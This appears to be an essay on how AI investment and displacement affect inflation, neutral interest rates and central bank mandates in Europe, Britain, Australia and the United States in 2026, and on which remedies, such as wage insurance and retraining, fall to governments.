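In *AI and monetary policy*, a July speech, the ECB's chief economist considers how AI could affect demand and prices in Europe (Lane, 2026). If AI activity stays concentrated in the United States and China, and its supply chain in Asia, European investment and energy demand will rise relatively little, but Europe will still pay more for commodities and for the goods that go into AI. If the technology spreads to Europe and companies there have to build their own infrastructure, demand will rise more.

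Britain already shows signs of the first case. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) says that demand for memory chips and similar products has raised export prices in China and the richer Asian economies, and that this has probably contributed to a small rise in British goods inflation. If import prices keep rising faster, domestic prices have to rise more slowly for total inflation to reach 2 percent. For example, if imports make up a fifth of consumer spending and import inflation rises by 2 percentage points, inflation in everything else has to fall by half a point to offset it.

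AI is a minor part of Britain's inflation problem, though. Inflation was 3.5 percent in September. Household energy and motor fuel accounted for about 60 percent of the excess over the target, and services for most of the rest. By late October, British gas futures were around 120 percent above their level before the conflict in the Middle East. In an ECB study that Lane cites, AI data centres added only about 2 percent to gas prices, even in the extreme case where gas supplied all their electricity.

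Australia has more of the American problem because companies are building data centres there. MacroBusiness' *Will you pay for AI to take your job?* (2026) reported that in July the RBA was concerned that these projects would compete with other businesses for workers and materials and keep interest rates higher for longer. Michael West Media's *AI boom, productivity malaise making RBA’s job harder* (2026) reported that in August Chris Kent, another assistant governor, said the AI boom meant that any given policy rate restrained the economy less.

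Kent was in effect describing a rise in the neutral rate. His colleague Penelope Smith had said in November 2025 that AI could raise Australia's neutral rate if it made productivity grow faster. At that time the midpoint of the RBA's model estimates of the nominal neutral rate was 2.9 percent, while Governor Michele Bullock thought the policy rate of 3.6 percent was close to neutral (AAP's *AI could push up the RBA's neutral interest rate level*). By August 2026 the policy rate was 4.35 percent, which is 1.45 percentage points above neutral by the models' estimate, but 0.75 points above it if neutral is 3.6 percent.

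AI could raise or lower the neutral rate in Europe. Schnabel, like Barr, expects higher productivity growth to raise it, which would make an unchanged policy rate looser. Lane describes a scenario in which investors move their money to the United States and China, so investment in Europe declines and the European neutral rate falls. An unchanged policy rate would then increasingly restrain the euro area economy. Lane already sees some elements of this scenario, such as euro area investors' large holdings of American technology shares, but he considers the net effect uncertain.

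Such a flow of savings could also make European mortgages more expensive, because European borrowers would compete for loans with companies building data centres in America. It would tend to weaken the euro too, which would raise import prices. The ECB could cut its policy rate to offset the higher borrowing costs, but that would weaken the euro further.

Countries without an AI boom of their own can still share in the productivity gains. In Lane's scenario, European firms license foreign AI, and incomes in Europe may be high even with little of the investment there. He also cites an OECD paper on countries that adopt AI late, which can buy cheaper goods from early adopters but may lose export customers to them.

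### Productivity and jobs outside the United States

Lane (2026) reports in *AI and the euro area economy* that AI use has spread rapidly among euro area firms and workers. Productivity growth there is still subdued, and Schnabel gives this as one reason to be more cautious than Greenspan was. She says American productivity data were already improving by the mid-1990s, although the figures Greenspan had at the time were weak. Her other reason, that people's expectations are more fragile after years of high inflation, resembles Paulson's and seems stronger.

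Schnabel thinks AI is more likely to raise inflation than to lower it in the short run. Lane is less sure how much demand will rise before the gains arrive. In the BIS model described earlier, fully anticipated gains raise inflation immediately, but Lane doubts that households know enough about their future incomes to behave as the model assumes.

In Britain, AI may have contributed to a rate rise by strengthening the economy. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, said in Zurich on 9 November that AI investment was one reason activity had held up better than expected, especially in business services (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026)). Five days earlier, the Bank's rate-setting committee had cited stronger activity as one reason for raising its policy rate. Bailey didn't estimate AI's contribution, which may have been small. He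 also warned that investors might be paying for gains that arrive late or never, a risk related to the Bank's warnings about AI debt.

The link is more direct in Australia, where the RBA cited rising technology prices when it raised its policy rate in 2026, according to Information Age's *How the AI boom is worsening Australia's inflation problem* (2026). In November, the RBA's Hunter warned that the AI boom could raise inflation and interest rates before productivity gains appear (ActionForex's *RBA's Hunter Warns AI Boom Could Lift Inflation and Interest Rates* (2026)).

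None of the three banks has found large job losses from AI. Schnabel says that firms adopting AI have mostly moved workers between tasks and become more productive. Hunter saw little evidence of large effects on total employment in advanced economies, but she noted weaker hiring of young people in the most exposed occupations (MacroBusiness, *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs*, 2026). In *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market*, Major (2026) introduced a tool that RBA staff can use to track exposed occupations, young workers and graduates, the groups where displacement might first appear.

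Such displacement would be hard to detect in Britain. Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in November that the job market was cooling because firms were hiring few people rather than firing many. Young people make up about 40 percent of the unemployed (Financial News' *Lombardelli says UK jobs market is cooling through weak hiring, not firing* (2026)). As in the United States, AI is only one possible cause of this pattern.

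### One point of unemployment under two mandates

Suppose inflation is at its 2 percent target, and AI then raises unemployment by one percentage point. Suppose also that each point of unemployment above the natural rate lowers inflation by 0.3 points over the next two years. (The 0.3 is illustrative, and estimates vary widely.) What each bank should do depends on why unemployment has risen.

| Why unemployment rose by a point | Inflation forecast if the policy rate stays put | Bank that puts prices first | Bank with a dual mandate |
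|---|---|---|---|
| Spending is too weak | 1.7 percent | Cuts | Cuts |
| Displaced workers can't do the available jobs | 2.0 percent | Holds | Holds, if it recognises the cause |
| Spending is too weak, but import prices keep rising faster | 2.0 percent | Holds | Cuts |

If spending is too weak, a bank with only an inflation goal has to cut interest rates to meet its target. To bring its inflation forecast back from 1.7 to 2 percent, it must raise spending until the extra unemployment is gone, which a dual-mandate bank also wants. Economists call this agreement between the two goals the "divine coincidence".

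The Bank of England reasoned this way before energy prices rose. In its November *Opening remarks* (2025), the Bank explained that if households and businesses stayed cautious, inflation could fall below target and the policy rate might have to be lower. In February 2026 it estimated the natural rate of unemployment at 4.75 percent and expected actual unemployment to exceed that by the equivalent of nearly 200,000 jobs, according to The Star's *Bank of England risks job market to tame inflation* (2026). The committee voted five to four that month to keep the policy rate at 3.75 percent, and the four wanted a cut.

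If the displaced workers can't do the available jobs, neither bank should cut rates, for the reason Cook gave. The dual-mandate bank is more likely to cut by mistake, because it responds directly to unemployment and may misread the rise as cyclical. A bank that puts prices first could also make this mistake, because it uses an estimate of slack to forecast inflation.

The mandates lead to different choices when spending is weak but something else holds inflation up. Suppose weak spending lowers the inflation forecast by 0.3 percentage points, while higher prices for imported chips and energy raise it by the same amount and look likely to keep rising. The forecast is then at the 2 percent target, so a bank that puts prices first has no reason to cut its rate, even though weak demand accounts for a percentage point of unemployment. A cut would push inflation above the target.

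A dual-mandate bank would weigh the two misses against each other. One common way to do this is to minimise

(π − 2)² + w(u − u*)²

where w is the weight on unemployment. In this example, inflation is 2.3 percent if the bank removes all the extra unemployment, and 2 percent if it removes none.

| Weight on unemployment, w | Extra unemployment that remains, points | Inflation, percent |
|---|---|---|
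| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 2.28 |

Even a modest weight on unemployment makes a large difference, because inflation in this example responds so little to slack that restoring the jobs raises it by less than 0.3 points. Schnabel would object that inflation sometimes responds more. During the pandemic, tight labour markets made it easier for workers to win higher pay and for firms to pass on their costs. If each point of unemployment changed inflation by one point, and import prices also added a point, a bank with equal weights on inflation and unemployment would remove only half of the extra unemployment and accept inflation of 2.5 percent.

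Even without a dual mandate, the ECB could also make the same decision as a central bank that has one. Its target applies over the medium term, so if it expected chip prices to stop rising within a year, its inflation forecast for later years would fall below 2 percent and it would have a reason to cut rates. The wording of the mandate matters most when the pressure on prices lasts.

### How the mandates have worked in practice

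Late 2026 is not a good test of the difference, because inflation is too high in all three countries that have raised rates. The Bank of England raised its rate to 4 percent on 4 November by eight votes to one, with the dissenter wanting a larger increase. It expects inflation to reach about 5 percent by mid-2027. Lombardelli warned that youth unemployment could leave "lasting scars" (Norman, 2026, *Bank of England warns youth jobs crisis risks leaving 'lasting scars'*), but she still saw a likely case for another increase.

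The RBA's explicit employment goal has not made it more lenient. Bullock said in September that unemployment probably needed to rise to ease the pressure on inflation, according to The Queenslander's *Labour pains* (2026). This fits the RBA's definition of full employment, because she thought Australia had more employment than it could sustain with stable prices. The Federal Reserve, which also has a dual mandate, raised its rate the same month.

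Schnabel supports her claim with the pandemic, when central banks with both kinds of mandate responded to inflation with similar force. But inflation was then so far above target that almost any mandate would have required higher rates. The events of 2011 are a better test. Oil had pushed inflation above 2 percent in both the euro area, where unemployment was about 10 percent, and the United States, where it was about 9 percent. The ECB raised its main policy rate twice, from 1 to 1.5 percent, while the Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero. The ECB reversed both increases before the end of the year.

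The mandates only partly explain that difference, since the German economy was strong and the two banks also judged the risk of lasting inflation differently. Still, if AI left many people unemployed while chip and electricity prices kept rising, central banks would face a choice more like the one in 2011 than the one after the pandemic.

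## What falls to elected governments

No central bank, whatever its mandate, can retrain a laid-off clerk or pay her rent. In the United States, Congress and the states decide whether to provide that help. Congress and the president also make the Federal Reserve's job easier or harder through their tax, tariff and energy policies.

### How the law divides the work

Congress levies taxes, decides federal spending and writes most of the rules for social insurance. It also sets the Federal Reserve's goals, and could change them by passing another law. The FOMC chooses the interest rate, and neither Congress nor the president has a vote. Governors serve terms of up to fourteen years, and a president can remove one only "for cause", the standard at issue in the court case over Lisa Cook. The Federal Reserve covers its costs from its own income, so legislators can't punish a rate increase by cutting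 its budget.

The law also restricts what the Federal Reserve can do with its money. It can make loans and buy certain securities, mainly government debt, but it can't give money away. Even its emergency lending to businesses needs the Treasury secretary's approval.

There is a practical reason for this division. Suppose a half-point rate cut lowers the interest on $2 trillion of floating-rate loans. Borrowers gain $10 billion a year at the expense of lenders. If a million displaced workers make up 0.6 percent of the labour force and have typical debts, they receive about $60 million of it, or $60 each. Congress could send the same $10 billion to those workers alone, at $10,000 each. (A rate cut also creates jobs, but not necessarily ones they can do.)

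The other reason is that deliberate redistribution needs voters' consent. Every rate change moves money between borrowers and savers, but only as a side effect of pursuing goals that Congress chose. Taxing the owners of AI companies to support the people their products replace is a decision about who should have what. Voters can't remove the members of the FOMC, so that decision should fall to legislators, whom they can vote out.

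### Where officials draw the line

Cook thinks education and workforce policy may address AI-related unemployment better than interest rates can. Barr was firmer in February, saying that a structural rise in the natural rate of unemployment would "certainly" require policies beyond the central bank's purview. In July, Barr's *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026) listed education, job training, competition and tax policy as ways to share AI's gains, but said these were "not within the remit of the Federal Reserve".

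Barr returned to the subject at Yale on 12 November. Labour's share of national income had fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), after staying between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century. IANS's *US* (2026) reported Barr's view that measurement problems explain some of the fall but not the trend. He thought much would depend on competition. Small businesses could use AI to grow if many companies sold good AI cheaply, but if a few companies dominated, their owners would keep most of the gains.

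Barr named the areas where governments could act, but he proposed no tax rate, training budget or antitrust case. Competition policy does affect his own work, though. Companies with strong rivals have to pass on more of their savings from AI in lower prices, so AI would reduce inflation more.

Mary Daly defines the central bank's role more narrowly. At Stanford on the same day, she said she wanted to bring the vast question of AI into the "narrow window where monetary policy must look" (Daly, 2026, *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum*). She looks at growth, productivity, inflation and the labour market, and the last two are the Federal Reserve's responsibilities by law. Yet in May she had called the barriers to lasting productivity growth from AI "largely regulatory", according to investingLive (2026), and regulation, like job training, is not the Federal Reserve's responsibility.

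### Matching the remedy to the problem

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies for workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Unemployment insurance is a buffer, for example, and a tax on automation is a brake. For monetary policy, a more useful way to sort these measures is by which problem each one addresses and how it would change the rate decision.

| Problem | Remedy | Effect on the central bank's task |
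|---|---|---|
| No income during a job search | Unemployment insurance | Supports spending, so there is less need for a rate cut |
| The new job pays less than the old one | Wage insurance | Lowers u* if people accept jobs sooner |
| Skills don't fit the vacancies | Retraining | Lowers u*, after months or years |
| Firms automate faster than workers can move | A tax on automation, or lower taxes on labour | Slows the rise in u*, but also the growth of y* |
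| Owners receive most of the gains | Taxes on profits or capital income, paid out to households | Raises consumption and probably r* |

Unemployment insurance is the quickest of these policies because it already exists and payments rise automatically with layoffs. In most states, benefits last up to 26 weeks, which is enough for an ordinary job search but not for learning a new occupation. Longer benefits would help people retrain, though they also lead some to look for work less urgently.

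Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job. If a clerk who earned $50,000 finds work in a shop at $38,000, a scheme that covers half the gap pays her $6,000 a year. She gets nothing if she doesn't take a job, so the scheme rewards her for going back to work, whereas unemployment benefits stop when she does.

A tax can discourage automation without making mortgages more expensive. In the earlier example, a system that replaced a clerk cost $52,000 a year, and the clerk cost $54,000. A 5 percent tax on the system's yearly cost would add $2,600, enough for the firm to keep the clerk. A one-point rise in interest rates would add only $2,000. But the tax would also discourage automation that makes everyone richer, and officials would have to decide which software replaces a person and which helps one. Cutting taxes on employment would avoid the need to classify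 software, but it would reduce tax revenue.

### What earlier programmes achieved

Barr called the record of past efforts to help displaced workers "not encouraging". The nearest American precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to imports. It paid for retraining and extended their income support while they studied. Congress let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022.

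A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Participants earned much less at first, because many were in class instead of at work, and still earned somewhat less after four years. This is the main evidence for Barr's pessimism. But people may have chosen two years of retraining because their prospects were unusually poor, and the comparison can't fully correct for that.

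In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman estimated how Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) affected workers' earnings. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others. Cases were assigned to investigators in a way that was close to random, so Hyman could compare workers who differed mainly in which investigator they got. Those who got into TAA earned about $50,000 more in total over the following ten years. The yearly advantage had vanished by the end of the decade, perhaps because the skills went out of date. With AI changing the demand for skills quickly, the benefit of a single course could fade sooner.

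TAA also included wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that eligible workers returned to jobs faster and earned more in total over the next few years. They estimate that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. But in a Canadian experiment in the 1990s, offering displaced workers a temporary earnings supplement had little effect on how soon they found jobs.

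The results for other retraining are just as uneven. In a large federal experiment, adding access to training money to job-search help did not raise job seekers' earnings over the next two and a half years. Programmes that prepare selected applicants for particular industries have done much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of these in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent. But the programmes mostly served low-wage workers and screened out many applicants, so it is uncertain whether they would work for a million former office workers at once.

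Scale was also a weakness of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson showed in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that in areas hit by Chinese imports, disability, retirement and medical benefits rose by far more than spending on TAA. Many people who go onto disability benefits never work again. If AI had a similar effect, the unemployment rate would understate the damage because it doesn't count these people.

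An AI version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) should probably drop the requirement to prove what caused a layoff. Under TAA, workers had to show that foreign trade had contributed to theirs. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder, since even economists with payroll records for millions of people still disagree about whether AI is causing layoffs. A programme open to anyone who loses a long-held job would avoid this problem. It would also help people who lose their jobs indirectly, such as a waiter whose café closed because the clerks who ate there were laid off.

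Some economists want governments to act before large job losses appear. In July, hundreds of them signed an open letter saying that institutions "must act now", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed it. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify failing to help workers today. But Daly said in May that she didn't foresee mass unemployment from AI, and Barr says there has been little displacement so far.

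Governments have a much stronger case for acting early on insurance than on training. Wage insurance costs almost nothing if few people lose their jobs, so Congress can create it without knowing what AI will do. To train workers, a government has to guess which skills AI will leave valuable, and ten years ago many would have guessed programming.

### How government choices change the rate decision

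Transfers to displaced workers support demand. In the earlier example, a million workers lost $60,000 each to the owners of the firms that replaced them, and consumption fell by $42 billion. If unemployment benefits replace 40 percent of the lost pay and a tax on the owners covers the cost, consumption falls by only $25 billion, and the FOMC has less reason to cut its rate. When AI investment is already making up for the lost consumption, as in 2026, the same transfers would slightly strengthen the case for a higher rate. The FOMC can offset the extra $17 billion of spending with a very small rate change, so this effect is not a reason to oppose the transfers.

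Limits on data centres have the opposite effect. According to a count that Lichtenberg cites, measures restricting them passed in 44 places in November. Other counts differ a little, partly because some votes came in late. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, found 41 measures, and voters favoured restrictions in all but one. Ohio had 21 of them. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, which keeps out the large AI sites, while Granville, Piqua and others banned all data centres. In Illinois, some of the votes were only advisory.

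These limits restrain the companies building data centres without affecting a family with a car loan, which higher interest rates can't do well. But the places that voted are small. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, an article for the advocacy group More Perfect Union, count 265,967 votes across 47 measures, an average of fewer than 6,000 per measure. Companies can usually build in the next county, so total construction may hardly change.

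Even a substantial cut in construction would have a modest effect on the policy rate. Suppose limits across the country prevented $100 billion of investment, 60 percent of which would have gone to imported equipment. GDP would fall by $40 billion, or 0.13 percent. Under the output-gap version of the simple rule, that would lower the prescribed rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Cheaper chips and electricity would provide some further relief, but computing capacity would also grow more slowly.

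State governments could have more influence than these towns. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, a senator-elect, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which may cost Texas as much as $3.3 billion. At the state rate of 6.25 percent, ending it would raise the yearly cost of $100 of servers from $26 to about $27.60. To do the same with monetary policy, the FOMC would have to raise interest rates by about 1.6 percentage points for everyone. (A company could still avoid the tax by building in a state that keeps its exemption.)

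Tariffs matter more for current inflation. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed's Daly says AI is not for now driving inflation* that Daly in June blamed inflation on tariffs and on energy and food prices rather than AI. Mehrotra and Waugh estimated that tariffs had added 0.2 to 0.4 points to core inflation. Without that addition, the simple rule would prescribe a rate 0.3 to 0.6 points lower, equivalent to one to two ordinary cuts. The relief would come only once, when prices adjusted, and the government would lose the tariff revenue.

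Energy policy can also help the central bank keep interest rates lower. A higher policy rate reduces demand for electricity, but only by making people poorer or less willing to build. Governments can speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, and regulators can make data centres pay for the grid connections they need. But new power lines take years to build, so permits issued in 2027 would do little to reduce inflation that year.

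### Pressure for lower rates

President Trump has demanded lower interest rates since he returned to office, and expected growth from AI gives any government a respectable reason to ask for them. The argument deserves a hearing because official estimates of spare capacity have been wrong for years at a time, and Greenspan was right to overrule his staff's worries in 1996. Elected leaders answer to voters for jobs and wages, so if they think unelected officials are holding back a boom by being too cautious, they have as much right to say so as any economist. Lower rates would also reduce the interest on the national debt, leaving more money for retraining or other spending.

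The objection to political control of interest rates is that a cut can raise spending and hiring before an election, while much of the inflation comes afterwards. Richard Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election. Inflation then rose sharply, though an oil shock and mistaken estimates of slack also contributed. In Turkey, an extreme case, President Erdoğan dismissed central bankers who resisted him. The bank cut its rate from 19 to 14 percent in late 2021, and inflation passed 80 percent the next year. Using records of presidents' contacts with Federal Reserve officials, Thomas Drechsel finds that political pressure in the United States has lastingly raised prices without noticeably raising output.

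AI makes such pressure harder to answer, because nobody can disprove a forecast of growth in 2030. At Warsh's confirmation hearing, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester warned against using AI as an excuse for policy, adding that "Too much depends on it", according to MeriTalk. Warsh's first months don't bear out this fear. Although Trump chose him, he supported a rate increase seven weeks before the midterm elections. The FOMC left its rate unchanged six days before the elections, which invites suspicion, but almost all participants expected further increases.

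Arguing with a central bank is different from threatening its members' jobs. An official persuaded by a good argument about productivity can explain why she changed her mind. But if she cuts rates because she fears dismissal, investors have reason to expect more inflation, and long-term rates may rise even as the policy rate falls. The attempt to remove Cook therefore matters for AI policy, whatever its stated grounds, because she has been one of the two officials voting for higher rates.

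Rugaber reports that the Federal Reserve calls AI "super intelligence" because a White House executive order requires federal agencies to use the term. The term implies an optimistic answer to one of the questions that Warsh's task force, whose leaders have ties to AI companies, is supposed to study.

### Whether central bankers should discuss social policy

Barr's Yale speech came nine days after elections in which AI was a prominent issue. Critics of such speeches think a central banker who talks about inequality, taxes or workers' bargaining power takes sides in a political argument without having stood for office. Politicians may then feel free to take sides on interest rates. Warsh argued similarly in 2025 that the Federal Reserve had weakened its claim to independence by straying into subjects such as climate change.

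Barr's defenders can reply that he was explaining the limits of his own job. If AI raises u*, the FOMC will have to leave interest rates alone while unemployment rises, and people will want to know why. It's better to tell them beforehand that training might help where rate cuts might not. The Federal Reserve also employs hundreds of economists, and legislators would be worse informed if they kept quiet about the labour market.

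Both sides have a point, and the useful distinction seems to be between describing an effect and recommending a law. An official who says that a shortage of training would raise u* is talking about monetary policy, but one who says that Congress should tax capital to pay for the training is not. Barr mostly describes effects, although his call for society to start preparing comes close to a recommendation. The same rule should apply to officials who think regulation is the problem. Daly's remark about regulatory barriers was as political as anything Barr said about training, but it is less likely to annoy people who want the Federal Reserve to talk less about inequality.

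### If governments don't act

If Congress does nothing, because its members disagree or because new programmes cost money, people will ask the Federal Reserve to compensate. Central banks did so after 2010 by keeping interest rates near zero and buying bonds, when governments in the United States and Europe cut their deficits while unemployment was still high. Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, repeatedly told Congress that monetary policy was "not a panacea", but he kept easing it.

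Supporters of cutting interest rates to help workers displaced by AI can argue that those workers can't wait for Congress to act. Even if lower rates re-employed only one in four of them, that would be more than a deadlocked Congress would achieve. Long unemployment damages skills and health, so some of the harm from waiting would be permanent. The law also requires the FOMC to pursue maximum employment under existing economic and political conditions.

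That last argument also supports the opposite conclusion. Without retraining, the highest sustainable level of employment is lower, and so the FOMC's employment goal is too. Bernanke could keep easing because unemployment was largely cyclical and inflation was mostly below 2 percent. With core inflation at 3.3 percent, similar easing would push prices up further, and people on low wages, including displaced workers who had found worse jobs, would be among those hurt.

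Cutting rates to compensate for inaction by Congress could also make it easier for Congress to keep waiting. Legislators who expect a rate cut have less reason to vote for an unpopular tax or an expensive programme, and if the cut causes inflation, they can blame the Federal Reserve. The FOMC could make waiting harder by publishing, with its regular projections, how much of any rise in unemployment it thinks lower rates can't reverse. The estimate would be imprecise, like every estimate of u*, but Congress would know roughly how many people it was leaving without help.
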